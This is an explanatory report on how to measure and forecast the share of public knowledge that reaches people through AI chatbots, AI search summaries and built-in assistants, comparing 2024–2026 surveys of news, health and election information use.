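# Forecasting how much public knowledge will pass through AI intermediaries

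## What it means for knowledge to pass through an AI intermediary

An AI intermediary is an AI system that composes an answer from other people's material and stands between the reader and the sources. ChatGPT acts as one when a person asks it what a new tariff will do to car prices. So does Google's search engine when it writes a paragraph on a drug's side effects and shows it above the links. Newspapers, broadcasters, search engines and social networks were intermediaries before AI, and researchers have long tried to work out how much of what people learn comes through each. For AI, the question is how large that share is now and how large it will become.

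Surveys from 2026 support figures from 1% to 57% for the share of people who get knowledge through AI, depending on what is counted. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 1% of people call AI their main source of news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% saw or used an AI-written answer in a search engine during the past week. These figures can both be accurate because they count different people doing different things. Anyone who wants to forecast "the share" therefore has to decide first which quantity to forecast.

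### How an AI answer differs from a ranked list

An AI intermediary produces a new text, while earlier intermediaries selected or ranked texts that other people wrote. A newspaper editor chooses which stories to print, a search engine ranks pages, and a social feed ranks posts. In each of these cases, the reader gets an item with an author, a date and a place of publication. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, writes that platforms ranked and distributed content, whereas an AI intermediary interprets it and recomposes it into an answer that the user never needs to leave. The answer may keep a sentence or two of a 2,000-word essay, or only its meaning. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) makes the same distinction between retrieving existing information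 and generating new content, and warns that people may lose the chance to judge a claim by where it came from.

The company behind a chatbot shapes its answers by training a model on a very large body of text, tuning it to follow instructions and adding filters that stop some kinds of output. The chatbot may also search the web and write from a few of the pages it finds, so one reply can mix material from training and retrieval. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots five-option questions about news that was hours old. In a comparison of chatbots with and without web search, accuracy ranged from 89% to 97% with search and from 51% to 61% without it, while blind guessing would give 20%. Some of what looks like reporting from a source can therefore be inference from what the model learned in training.

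An AI intermediary still selects among sources, but its selection is hidden from the reader. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering questions about the same events drew on materially different pools of sources. When the questions were in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) likewise found that Google's AI answers and its ordinary results rest on substantially different sources. Someone who scrolls through search results can still find a low-ranked page, but an AI answer shows no trace of the pages the system passed over, which is why *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) treats omissions as harder to detect in a synthesis than in a ranking.

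*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that generative AI systems have much in common with search engines and social platforms, which also select by algorithm. Editors, too, have always rewritten and condensed other people's copy. But a newspaper prints the same copy for all its readers, and anyone can look it up later, while an AI system writes for what the Council of Europe calls an "audience of one". Because no archive holds what the public was told, the share of public knowledge that passes through AI is harder to measure and also more interesting.

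### Three routes to the reader

People reach AI answers by three routes, and the routes differ mainly in how much the person intended.

A person opens a standalone chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, on purpose. The user frames the question, can ask follow-up questions, and will usually remember using the chatbot, which helps them report it in surveys.

An AI search summary is an AI-written answer that a search engine shows above its links, such as Google's AI Overviews. The user asks for search results, and the company decides whether to add a summary. That decision varies by subject. The Reuters Institute notes that Google switches AI Overviews off for some queries about breaking news and shows a row of press stories instead, while more contextual questions about the same events bring up a summary.

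The remaining route is the assistant that comes with a phone, browser or app and offers to explain a post or summarize a page. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) reports that about a quarter of respondents had encountered AI on their devices in the past week, and about a fifth had encountered it in social or messaging apps. It groups search summaries and built-in assistants together as incidental exposure, meaning AI that people encounter while using a service for something else. The categories overlap because some products, such as Gemini, are both an app that people open and an assistant on Android phones. Someone who uses Gemini both ways may not know which survey answer to choose.

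Journalism that reporters produce with AI help should be counted separately, because readers still get it from a newspaper that is responsible for the text. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that judged about 9% of new articles to be partly or wholly AI-generated, mostly without disclosure. AI summaries on publishers' own pages are harder to classify. For example, The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) opens with three bullet points labeled "AI-Generated Summary". A reader who stops there has read an AI text, but one that the publisher attached to its own article. Such summaries shouldn't count as AI intermediaries, because what matters here is whether a company outside the newsroom decides what the reader gets from the article.

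### Reach, frequency, main source and attention

Reach is the percentage of people who use a source at least once in a stated period, usually a week. It is the easiest figure to collect and the one headlines report. Because most people use several sources, reach figures can add up to more than 100%. Press Gazette (2026) puts worldwide reach for news in 2021 at 63% for television, 64% for news websites, and 56% for social and video networks, which total 183%.

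Frequency is how often the people reached use the source. Surveys tend to record it in words rather than numbers. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across the summaries at least sometimes and 59% often or extremely often. "Often" has no fixed numerical meaning, and for someone who searches twice a week it may mean two encounters. People can also see a summary without reading it. *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which draws on a survey from six months earlier, puts the share of adults who ever read them at 60%.

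Main-source share is the percentage of people who name a source as their most important one. The shares add up to 100% because each person names one source, but a source that everyone ranks second has a share of zero. Main-source share can also rise while reach falls. Between 2021 and 2026, the weekly reach of social and video networks for news fell from 56% to 54%, while the share of people calling them their main source rose from 22% to 30%.

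A source's attention share is the fraction of the time each person spends on information sources that goes to that source, averaged over the population. The economist Andrea Prat developed the measure to judge media mergers. If person *i* gives *h*ᵢₛ hours to source *s* and *H*ᵢ hours to all sources together, the attention share of *s* is the mean of *h*ᵢₛ / *H*ᵢ.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat gives the example of a country of 20 million people with two television channels. Ten million people watch the first channel for an hour each week and get no other news. The other ten million watch the second channel for an hour, but five million of them also spend an hour with a newspaper, and the remaining five million spend an hour on each of three other sources. The two channels have equal ratings and each reaches half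 the country, but their attention shares are 50% and 18.75%. Neither ratings nor reach would show that half the population gets all its news from the first channel.

The measure needs data on individuals. Prat's earlier summary, *Can we measure media power?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), drew on a US survey that asked each respondent where they got political news. If a survey records which sources people use but not how long they spend on each, the researcher has to assume how people divide their time.

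The measures can give very different results for the same chatbot use. Suppose 100 adults each have ten news occasions a week, where an occasion is one attempt to find something out or one encounter with an answer. Ten of them use a chatbot for news, each on two of their ten occasions. The chatbot's reach is 10%, and its share of occasions is 2% (20 of 1,000). If one of the ten would name it as their most important source, its main-source share is 1%.

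That calculation assumes that chatbot users follow the news as much as everyone else. They probably follow it more, since the Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Suppose the ten users have twenty occasions a week and everyone else still has ten.

| Measure | Equal news use | Chatbot users follow news twice as much |
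|---|---|---|
| Weekly reach | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all news occasions | 2% | 3.6% |
| Attention share | 2% | 2% |

The share of occasions rises because heavy users account for more of the occasions. Attention share doesn't change, because it weights each person equally however much news they consume. Occasions are the better unit for measuring the traffic that publishers lose, while attention share comes closer to measuring influence over a public in which everyone has one vote.

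### The accounting

The pieces fit together in one sum. For a given subject, take each route in turn and multiply the number of people reached by the occasions per person, and then by the part of those occasions that ends with the AI answer, with no source opened. Add the routes and divide by all the occasions on which people sought or met information on that subject:

AI share = Σ (*N* × *f* × *e*) / *T*

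Here *N* is the number of people reached by one route, *f* the average number of occasions on which each person uses it, *e* the fraction of those occasions on which the person stops at the answer, and *T* the total number of occasions by any means. Occasions can be added across routes if each is assigned to only one, but the numbers of people can't be added because many people use more than one route.

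In the earlier example of 100 adults with 1,000 news occasions a week, suppose half of the chatbot occasions end with the chatbot's answer. That gives 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10 occasions. If 50 people also see one search summary each on a news topic every week and stop there four times in five, that adds 40. If 20 people use a built-in assistant once a fortnight and never go further, that adds another 10. The total is 60 occasions, or 6%. If the 50 people see three summaries a week, within the same 1,000 occasions, the total rises to 140, or 14%, so the share more than doubles with no change in the number of people reached.

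This matters because *N* is the only term that surveys measure well, and even those measurements have limited precision. Simon and colleagues polled about 2,000 people in each of nine countries through online quota samples, and they treat differences of two percentage points as not meaningful. An error of that size matters much more for the 9% who use AI for news than for a figure of 57%.

Frequency is only partly measured. Surveys sort people into daily and weekly users, and companies hold exact logs, but few records combine how often a person asks with what they asked about. The evidence for the fraction *e* is weaker still. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original sources. Taken at face value, a little under half of the users regularly click through. The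 institute warns that such answers are distorted by poor recall and the wish to look diligent, and "often" doesn't specify a number. An occasion that ends with the AI answer also doesn't prove substitution, the use of that answer in place of a visit to a source, because some people wouldn't have opened a source anyway.

The total *T* is close to a guess for every subject. Nobody counts every time a person learns something about the news, for example, including from a colleague or a car radio. A published estimate of the AI share should therefore include a range, and most of its width will come from uncertainty in *f*, *e* and *T*.

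### Why news, health and elections need separate estimates

A figure for "information" in general would mislead about all three subjects. In Simon's survey, 38% of people had used generative AI in the past week to get information of some kind, about four times as many as had used it for news. People get news so often that a chatbot needs many uses to gain a visible share of the total. Google's restrictions on breaking news also limit how much of it reaches people through AI in search, but they don't limit other news.

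Health questions come in bursts. A person with a new diagnosis may ask forty in a week and then none for a year, so weekly reach understates how many people rely on an AI answer at some point when they are ill. The fraction *e* also means something different for health questions, because the alternative to an AI answer is often a doctor or pharmacist as well as a website. Click records don't show whether the patient went on to see a doctor or pharmacist.

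People need election information mostly in the weeks before a vote, so an annual average would hide the peak. The relevant population is eligible voters, and the answer to a single question about a little-known local candidate may decide someone's vote, which the tenth headline they read that day would not.

Survey categories add a practical difficulty. Simon reports separate figures for researching a topic, answering factual questions and asking for advice, but a question about a rash or a ballot measure could fall under any of them. To combine subjects into one total, a forecaster would also have to decide how much a question about a football score should count relative to one about chest pain, and no data set provides those weights.

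## Surveys of news use and of AI answers in search

Most of the evidence on how many people AI intermediaries reach comes from three series of surveys. All three show growth, but their questions differ so much that results from two surveys of the same country in the same year can differ by more than the growth either series has measured.

### The three series

The Digital News Report covers the most countries. For its latest edition, YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each, for the Reuters Institute (2026). The share who used an AI chatbot for news in the past week was 10%, up from 7% in 2025. This figure excludes people who only read AI search summaries. According to the Reuters Institute, most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that weekly use reached 12% in Greece and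 14% in South Korea but didn't rise in the UK or the US.

A smaller series of surveys covers AI in more detail. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. They asked which tasks people had tried to use AI for "in the last week", and told them to include failed attempts. The Reuters Institute team ran a similar survey in 2024, and Simon and colleagues added Australia, Finland and Norway in 2026. The trend figures still cover only the original six countries.

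| Share of adults in the six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use any standalone AI tool weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used AI to get information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used AI to get news in the past week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Simon and colleagues report that daily use grew even faster than weekly use, from 7% to 16% and then 28%. The share of weekly users who use AI daily therefore rose from about 39% in 2024 to about 55% in 2026, an increase that weekly reach doesn't measure.

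The surveys are about fourteen months apart, so treating each step as one year's growth overstates the yearly pace by about a sixth. YouGov collected the answers in March and April 2024, June and July 2025, and August and September 2026. The average also covers only six countries, so a single country can move it. Between 2024 and 2025, news use rose from 4% to 11% in Argentina, which accounts for about half of the rise in the average. Over the same period, it rose from 3% to 6% in Japan and stayed at 2% in both the UK and France.

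In August 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,153 US adults. It asked those who get news on a phone, computer or tablet whether they get it often, sometimes, rarely or never from "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini". Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports the results of the same question a year later. The share answering "often" or "sometimes" rose from 9% to 15%, and the share answering "never" fell from 75% to 65%. The percentages describe all adults, because people who don't use the internet or who get no news on digital devices count as "never".

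This American rise and the flat US figure in the Digital News Report can both be right. The Reuters Institute published its report in June 2026, so its interviews ended at least two months before those that Haner describes. The questions also measure different things, since a person who "sometimes" gets news from a chatbot may not have done so in the past week.

### Why one country gives such different figures

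Another American survey produced a figure of 13%, but it doesn't belong in the same series as the 9% and 15% figures. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 members of the same Pew panel in February 2026. They first asked whether people ever use an AI chatbot, and 49% said yes. They then asked those users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever use chatbots for each of several purposes. Among the users, 27% said they use chatbots to get news, which is 13% of all adults.

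In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 adults from its own panel a question almost identical to the August one, and reported the result in *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*.

| Survey of US adults | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, June 2025 | Used AI to get news in the past week | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 9% |
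| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Get news from chatbots at least rarely | 25% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 19% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Get news from chatbots at least rarely | 39% |
| Haner, August 2026 | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Haner, August 2026 | Get news from chatbots at least rarely | 35% |

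Taken literally, "ever" includes "rarely", so the February figure should lie between the 25% of August 2025 and the 35% of August 2026. Instead, it is about half the August 2025 figure. Growth over time can't explain a figure that is too low for its date, so the cause must be how the researchers asked.

The most likely cause is the set of answers. Someone who has asked a chatbot about the news twice can tick "rarely" on a four-point scale, but may well choose "no" if the only options are "yes" and "no". The verbs also differ, since people can "get news from" a chatbot while asking it about something else, whereas "use chatbots to get news" describes a purpose. The February survey also put the question only to people who had already said they use chatbots, which excludes anyone who uses Gemini on their phone but doesn't think of it as a chatbot. An experiment that gave each wording to a random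 half of one sample would show how much each difference matters.

Verasight's figures differ for another reason, probably that its panel contains different kinds of people. Its 19% is four points above the 15% that Haner reports, even though chatbot use was growing and Verasight's interviews took place two months earlier. A forecaster should therefore use changes within one series and treat a level from a single panel as uncertain by several points.

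### Adding AI answers in search

Far more people see AI answers in a search engine than ask a chatbot for news. In 2025, Simon and colleagues asked people in six countries whether they had seen any AI-generated answers to their search queries in the last week, and 54% said they had. France lowered that average because only 29% said yes there, where Google had not launched AI Overviews, compared with an average of 59% in the other five countries. The 57% for 2026 is most likely an average of all nine countries, because Simon gives it beside other nine-country averages, so comparing it with the 54% is a poor way to estimate growth.

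American figures show a clearer increase. Eddy reports that the share of adults who come across AI summaries at least sometimes rose from 65% in August 2025 to 77% in August 2026, and the share who do so "often" or "extremely often" rose from 45% to 59%. Reading the summaries is a better measure of how much knowledge people get from them than coming across them. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of people said they ever read the summaries, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure.

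For information in general, 42% of adults in the same February survey said they use chatbots to look it up. Adding people who read AI summaries in search results brings the total to at least 60%, even if every chatbot user also reads the summaries.

The calculation for news is harder because these questions don't cover what the summaries were about. The table below combines the 9% who used AI for news in 2026 with different fractions of the 57% who saw a summary. The lower end of each range is the total if the two groups overlap as much as possible, and the upper end is the total if they don't overlap.

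| Summary viewers who saw one on a news subject that week | Weekly reach of AI for news |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9–15% |
| 1 in 5 | 11–20% |
| 2 in 5 | 23–32% |

The two inputs may cover slightly different sets of countries, but that matters much less than the uncertainty in the first column. A sizable fraction is reasonable to expect because the Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 63% of US adults get news through search engines at least sometimes, seven times the share who got it from chatbots. But Google withholds its summaries from many searches about breaking news, which would lower the fraction. The figure for chatbots alone is best read as a lower bound on AI's reach for news, and the true figure could be two or three times as high.

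### Who the users are and what they ask for

People who get news from chatbots are younger than average and more interested in news. In the 2026 Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use was 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those not very interested. It was also above average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), which the institute attributes partly to greater interest in news among these groups.

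The age gap depends heavily on the product. In 2025, Simon and colleagues found that 47% of people aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. Use of Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI did not really differ by age, probably because both companies had built the assistants into software that people of all ages already used. AI search summaries also appear in software people already use. The young age of today's chatbot users is therefore little help in predicting who will get AI answers through search. A forecast that assumes use will grow only as younger generations replace older ones would underestimate how fast AI answers will spread through search.

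People who use chatbots for news often want help with news they already have. Across 45 markets in 2026, the Reuters Institute found that 42% of these users had asked a follow-up question, 35% had asked for the latest news, 34% for a summary, 33% for a judgment on how reliable a source is, and 30% for a story in simpler terms. Users in Taiwan and South Korea most often just ask for the news, while questions about a source's reliability rank high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak.

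In the six-country survey of 2025, the most common use was asking for the latest news (54%), followed by asking follow-up questions (47%). The change of order may reflect the different countries more than any change in habits. The 2025 figures also rest on only 731 users. Simon and colleagues report that 48% of the youngest users had asked for a story to be made easier to understand, against 27% of those aged 55 and over, but the youngest group had only 86 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the 48% would be uncertain by about ten points either way. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between young and old, but it could explain smaller differences between age groups.

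The finding that 1% call AI their main source can miss these uses. A person who reads a newspaper report and then asks a chatbot whether the newspaper is reliable will still name the newspaper as the main source, even though the chatbot's answer may determine whether that person believes the report.

### Trust among users and non-users

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, 20% of people said they trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else.

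Two explanations would fit this gap, and they lead to different forecasts. If people who already trust chatbots are the ones who start using them, growth will bring in more sceptical people, and trust among users should fall. If using a chatbot builds trust, overall trust should rise along with use. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by interviewing the same people in successive years, but not from a single survey, which doesn't record what today's users thought before they started.

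Other surveys find even more trust among users. Simon reports that in 2026, 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted it, as did 75% of those who had used it to answer factual questions. These figures come from nine countries and concern tasks people had just used AI for, which may explain why they exceed 44%.

People seem able to trust a chatbot without believing that it makes few mistakes. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked the 1,240 respondents who get news from chatbots at least rarely how easily they could tell what was true there. A third found it difficult, 24% found it easy and 42% weren't sure. About half said they come across news there that they think is inaccurate at least sometimes, and Haner puts that share at 57% a year later. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that the youngest users were more likely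 to report such errors than the oldest (59% to 36%). Young people may encounter more errors, perhaps because they ask more questions, or they may be quicker to spot them.

Convenience helps to explain why people keep using AI. When Simon and his colleagues asked why people use it, 64% chose faster and easier answers and 21% chose more reliable information. This seems to conflict with another Reuters Institute finding, that use of chatbots for news is higher in markets where more people trust them, and that this link is stronger than it is for social media. Both findings make sense if people need some minimum of trust before they open a chatbot, and convenience then determines how often they return.

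Distrust may stop users from believing a search summary, but they still see it because the search company puts it on the page. Among Americans who came across these summaries in 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 54% trusted the information a lot or some, and 46% not too much or not at all. Only 20% called the summaries very or extremely useful, while 52% called them somewhat useful.

In 2025, Simon and colleagues found that only 20% of people who distrust AI search answers say they always or often click the links, compared with 46% of those who trust them. People may click mainly to learn more, or those who click may come to trust the answers because the linked pages support them.

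### How far the answers can be wrong

All these figures depend on what people remember and how they understand the question. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rail strike on Tuesday may not count that as "getting news" when surveyed on Sunday. Such omissions lower the figures, while the instruction to count failed attempts raises them.

How the surveys choose respondents also affects their accuracy. YouGov fills its quotas with people who volunteer for online panels. Simon and colleagues note that such panels contain too many educated and politically active people and too few who are seldom online. Because these traits are associated with AI use, the surveys probably overestimate it. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, which lets it calculate a margin of error of 1.6 points for the full sample, but that margin doesn't account for people who decline to take part. In the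 February 2026 survey, 87% of the panel members invited took part, but Gottfried and colleagues give a response rate of 3% after counting everyone who refused to join the panel or dropped out earlier.

Comparing the two kinds of panel suggests how large the difference could be. Simon reports that 49% of Americans used AI tools weekly in August and September 2026. Six months earlier, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% ever used a chatbot and 34% used one at least several times a week. Growth over those months explains some of the gap, and prompting people with a list of brands may explain some too, but volunteers for online panels are probably also keener on AI. If that bias stays about the same from year to year, it distorts the levels more than the trend.

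A further difficulty is that people may not recognize AI answers in search. In the 2025 six-country survey, 54% said they had seen one in the past week and 19% didn't know. If everyone who didn't know had seen one, the true figure would be 73%. Eddy says the US increase may have occurred because the summaries became more common, because people noticed them more, or both. The share of Americans who weren't sure fell from 13% to 9% over the same year, which is consistent with people noticing them more, but the drop is too small to explain the whole increase.

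People also report AI answers that they may never have seen. The 29% in France is hard to explain without such mistakes. Google handled 89% of French searches in June 2025, and Simon and colleagues knew of no launch of AI Overviews there at the time. Bing, which did show AI answers, had 5%. Some respondents may have used several search engines or counted answers from a chatbot, but others probably mistook an ordinary highlighted extract for an AI answer. Such mistakes raise the figure while unnoticed AI summaries lower it, and there is no reason to assume that the two effects cancel out.

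### A niche or a gateway

One reading of these surveys is that AI remains a niche source of news. Most Americans never get news from a chatbot, and Haner reports that 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting it. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes a Pew poll in which 1% turn first to a chatbot for breaking news, compared with 36% who turn to a preferred news organization and 28% to a search engine. People who do use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely anyway, so a chatbot is probably one of many sources for them.

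Simon argues instead that AI is already a gateway to information. He points to the 38% who use it to get information and the larger number who encounter it in search. In the six countries, 24% had used AI in the past week to research a topic, 20% to ask for advice and 18% to answer factual questions. People who use AI for information also say they use news sites less and search engines even less. On this view, the figure for news is low partly because people may count a question about public affairs as "researching a topic".

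Chatbots are a niche source for the day's news, at least in the UK and the US. AI's role in public knowledge as a whole is not niche, because AI answers in search reach most people. The poll on breaking news also only partly supports the view that AI is niche. The share of people who turn first to search engines has nearly doubled from 15% in 2018, so more people now start on pages where a company can place an AI answer whenever it chooses.

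There is strong evidence that people see AI answers in search, but weak evidence that they rely on them. In 2025, a third of those who had seen AI answers told Simon and colleagues that they always or often click through, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never. If these responses are accurate, many AI answers lead people to a source, but if people overstate how often they click, much of their searching already ends at the AI answer.

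## Surveys of health and election information

Americans use chatbots more for health information than for news, and more for news than for election information, according to surveys from 2026. The percentages for all three depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### How many people ask about their health

KFF, an American nonprofit for health policy research and polling, provides the best measure of growth. In June 2024, 17% of US adults told KFF that they used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information and advice. The share was 29% when KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026. KFF calls this nearly a doubling, although it is a rise of about 70%. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of three points, so the twelve-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Wording may explain a little of it, because KFF's 2024 report refers to "AI chatbots" and its 2026 report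 to "AI tools or chatbots".

Other surveys use different periods and answer scales. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives the share who had turned to a chatbot in the past year. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports on a West Health-Gallup Center survey of more than 5,500 adults. The Pew Research Center asked in October 2025 how often people get health information from chatbots, and EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* gives some of the results, including that 59% never do. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey in which 3,488 members of Pew's panel were asked whether they ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons.

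| Survey of US adults | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, June 2024 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 17% |
| Pew, October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | about 20% |
| Pew, October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least rarely | about 41% |
| West Health-Gallup, October–December 2025 | Use AI for physical or mental health information | about 25% |
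| KFF, February–March 2026 | Turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Only KFF's two monthly figures form a trend. Pew's 20% and 34% come from the same panel eight months apart, but they don't show rapid growth, because the 34% counts people who "ever" use chatbots for health information, including those who would answer "rarely". The closer comparison is between 41% and 34%, which would mean that health use fell while overall chatbot use was still rising slowly.

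As with news, the wording is the more likely explanation. The June survey asked a yes-or-no question, and put it only to the 51% of adults who had already said they use a chatbot (Pew Research Center, 2026).

KFF's figures are also odd because 32% of adults used a chatbot for health in the past year and 29% do so every month, which implies that nine out of ten users ask at least monthly. Sampling error and a few months of growth could account for some of this. The response scale probably accounts for more, because a person who asked dozens of health questions during one bad week can't answer accurately about a typical month. The 29% may be closer to the share of people who regard AI as a normal place to ask about health than to the share who ask every month.

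Use declines with age, but less steeply than for some other subjects. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64, and 17% of those 65 and over. They also found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. In KFF's May poll, however, monthly use was about three in ten across income groups. Both findings can be right if fewer lower-income adults use chatbots, but those users turn to them more often for health.

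### Speed, cost and access to a doctor

Speed is the most common reason people give for using AI in every survey that included the question. In KFF's poll of early 2026, 65% of those who had used AI for health called quick or immediate information a major reason. Wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional was cited by 41%, and feeling more comfortable looking it up privately by 36%.

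Many people like getting health information from chatbots for free, but a much smaller group uses them because they can't afford a health professional. About two-thirds of the people Kikuchi and colleagues count as health users use chatbots to get health information "at little to no cost". Only 19% of users told KFF that being unable to afford a health professional was a major reason. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 27% of recent users said they hadn't wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they couldn't.

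That smaller group is concentrated among the young and the poor. KFF found that 32% of users with household incomes under $40,000 gave cost as a major reason. Among users under 30, 38% gave having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment as a major reason, compared with 18% of all users. Adults without health insurance were about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about mental health (30% versus 14%).

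People also ask chatbots about matters a doctor has raised. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of adults use chatbots to find the cause of symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. The West Health-Gallup survey found that more than half, presumably of users, turn to AI before or after seeing a doctor.

### Doctors, social media and what users do next

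AI has caught up with social media as a source of health information when measured by monthly use. KFF found in May 2026 that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, compared with 31% for social media. People aged 30 to 49 lean towards AI, while those under 30 and those with lower incomes lean towards social media. Social media may still be ahead in frequent use, as 16% of adults use it for health information every day.

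KFF found that 80% of people were confident they could tell whether health information from a doctor was true or false, compared with 77% for family and friends, 61% for social media and 56% for AI chatbots. In Pew's October 2025 survey, chatbots ranked last among seven sources of health information, with 7% of adults using them often or extremely often. Among people who do use chatbots for health, however, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful.

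In KFF's poll of early 2026, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health in the past year, and 42% of those users did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. For mental health, 16% had used it, and 58% of those users did not follow up. So about 12% of all adults used AI for physical health without following up, and about 9% did so for mental health, with some people in both groups.

These figures set an upper limit on how many people used AI in place of a doctor, and the true number is probably well below it. Someone who asks how long a sprained ankle stays swollen would rarely have booked an appointment. The AI answer replaced a website, a call to a relative, or nothing at all. A useful survey would ask what people would have done without the chatbot, and whether its answer led them to cancel or delay a planned visit. KFF asked how often people check what they learn against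 another website, but only for information from social media, which 35% check at least most of the time.

### Why health is ahead of news

The Pew Research Center found that 9% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Two months later, about 20% of the same panel said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. This gap is too large to be a product of question wording, and it is similar when those who answered "rarely" are included.

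Part of the reason must be that the alternatives to a chatbot are easier to get for news than for health. News is mostly free and reaches people without their asking, so a chatbot saves them little. An answer from a doctor takes an appointment and often a fee. A chatbot can also respond to a person's own case, which a health website can't. Among people who use AI for health, 41% told KFF that they had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. They make up 13% of all adults, while 77% of adults say they worry about the privacy of such information.

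Chatbots may also have become useful for health earlier than for news. Medical knowledge changes slowly enough that a model can answer many health questions from its training, but it needs a working web search to answer questions about this morning's news.

Trust probably matters less in explaining the difference between health and news, though it may help to explain why people use chatbots less for elections than for either. In 2024, KFF found that 29% of adults trusted chatbots to provide reliable information on health and 19% on politics, compared with 48% on technology and 54% on practical tasks such as cooking. No survey has asked the same people why they take one subject to a chatbot and not another, so the weight given to each explanation is a judgment.

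### The 2026 US elections

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 American adults in a Pew survey said they were using chatbots to learn about the coming midterm elections. The survey ran from October 12 to 18, 2026, more than two weeks before election day, so it missed people who study their ballot at the last moment.

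The local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. The relative gap was wider than for health, where the shares were roughly 40% and 25%. Older people have more reason to ask about their health, which may offset some of their reluctance to use chatbots.

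The 427 people in the survey who used chatbots for election information could name several purposes.

| What they asked chatbots for | Share of these users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on issues | 76% | 6% |
| Checking claims heard or read elsewhere | 71% | 6% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% | 5% |
| Suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | 40% | 3% |
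| Registration, polling places or voting by mail | 40% | 3% |

The shares of users have a margin of error of 5.7 points. Asking for suggestions on how to choose is also broader than asking for the name of a candidate. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson had it list every race, described his political views and then compared the candidates issue by issue. In an earlier conversation, ChatGPT had declined to discuss politics with him. This time it declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage.

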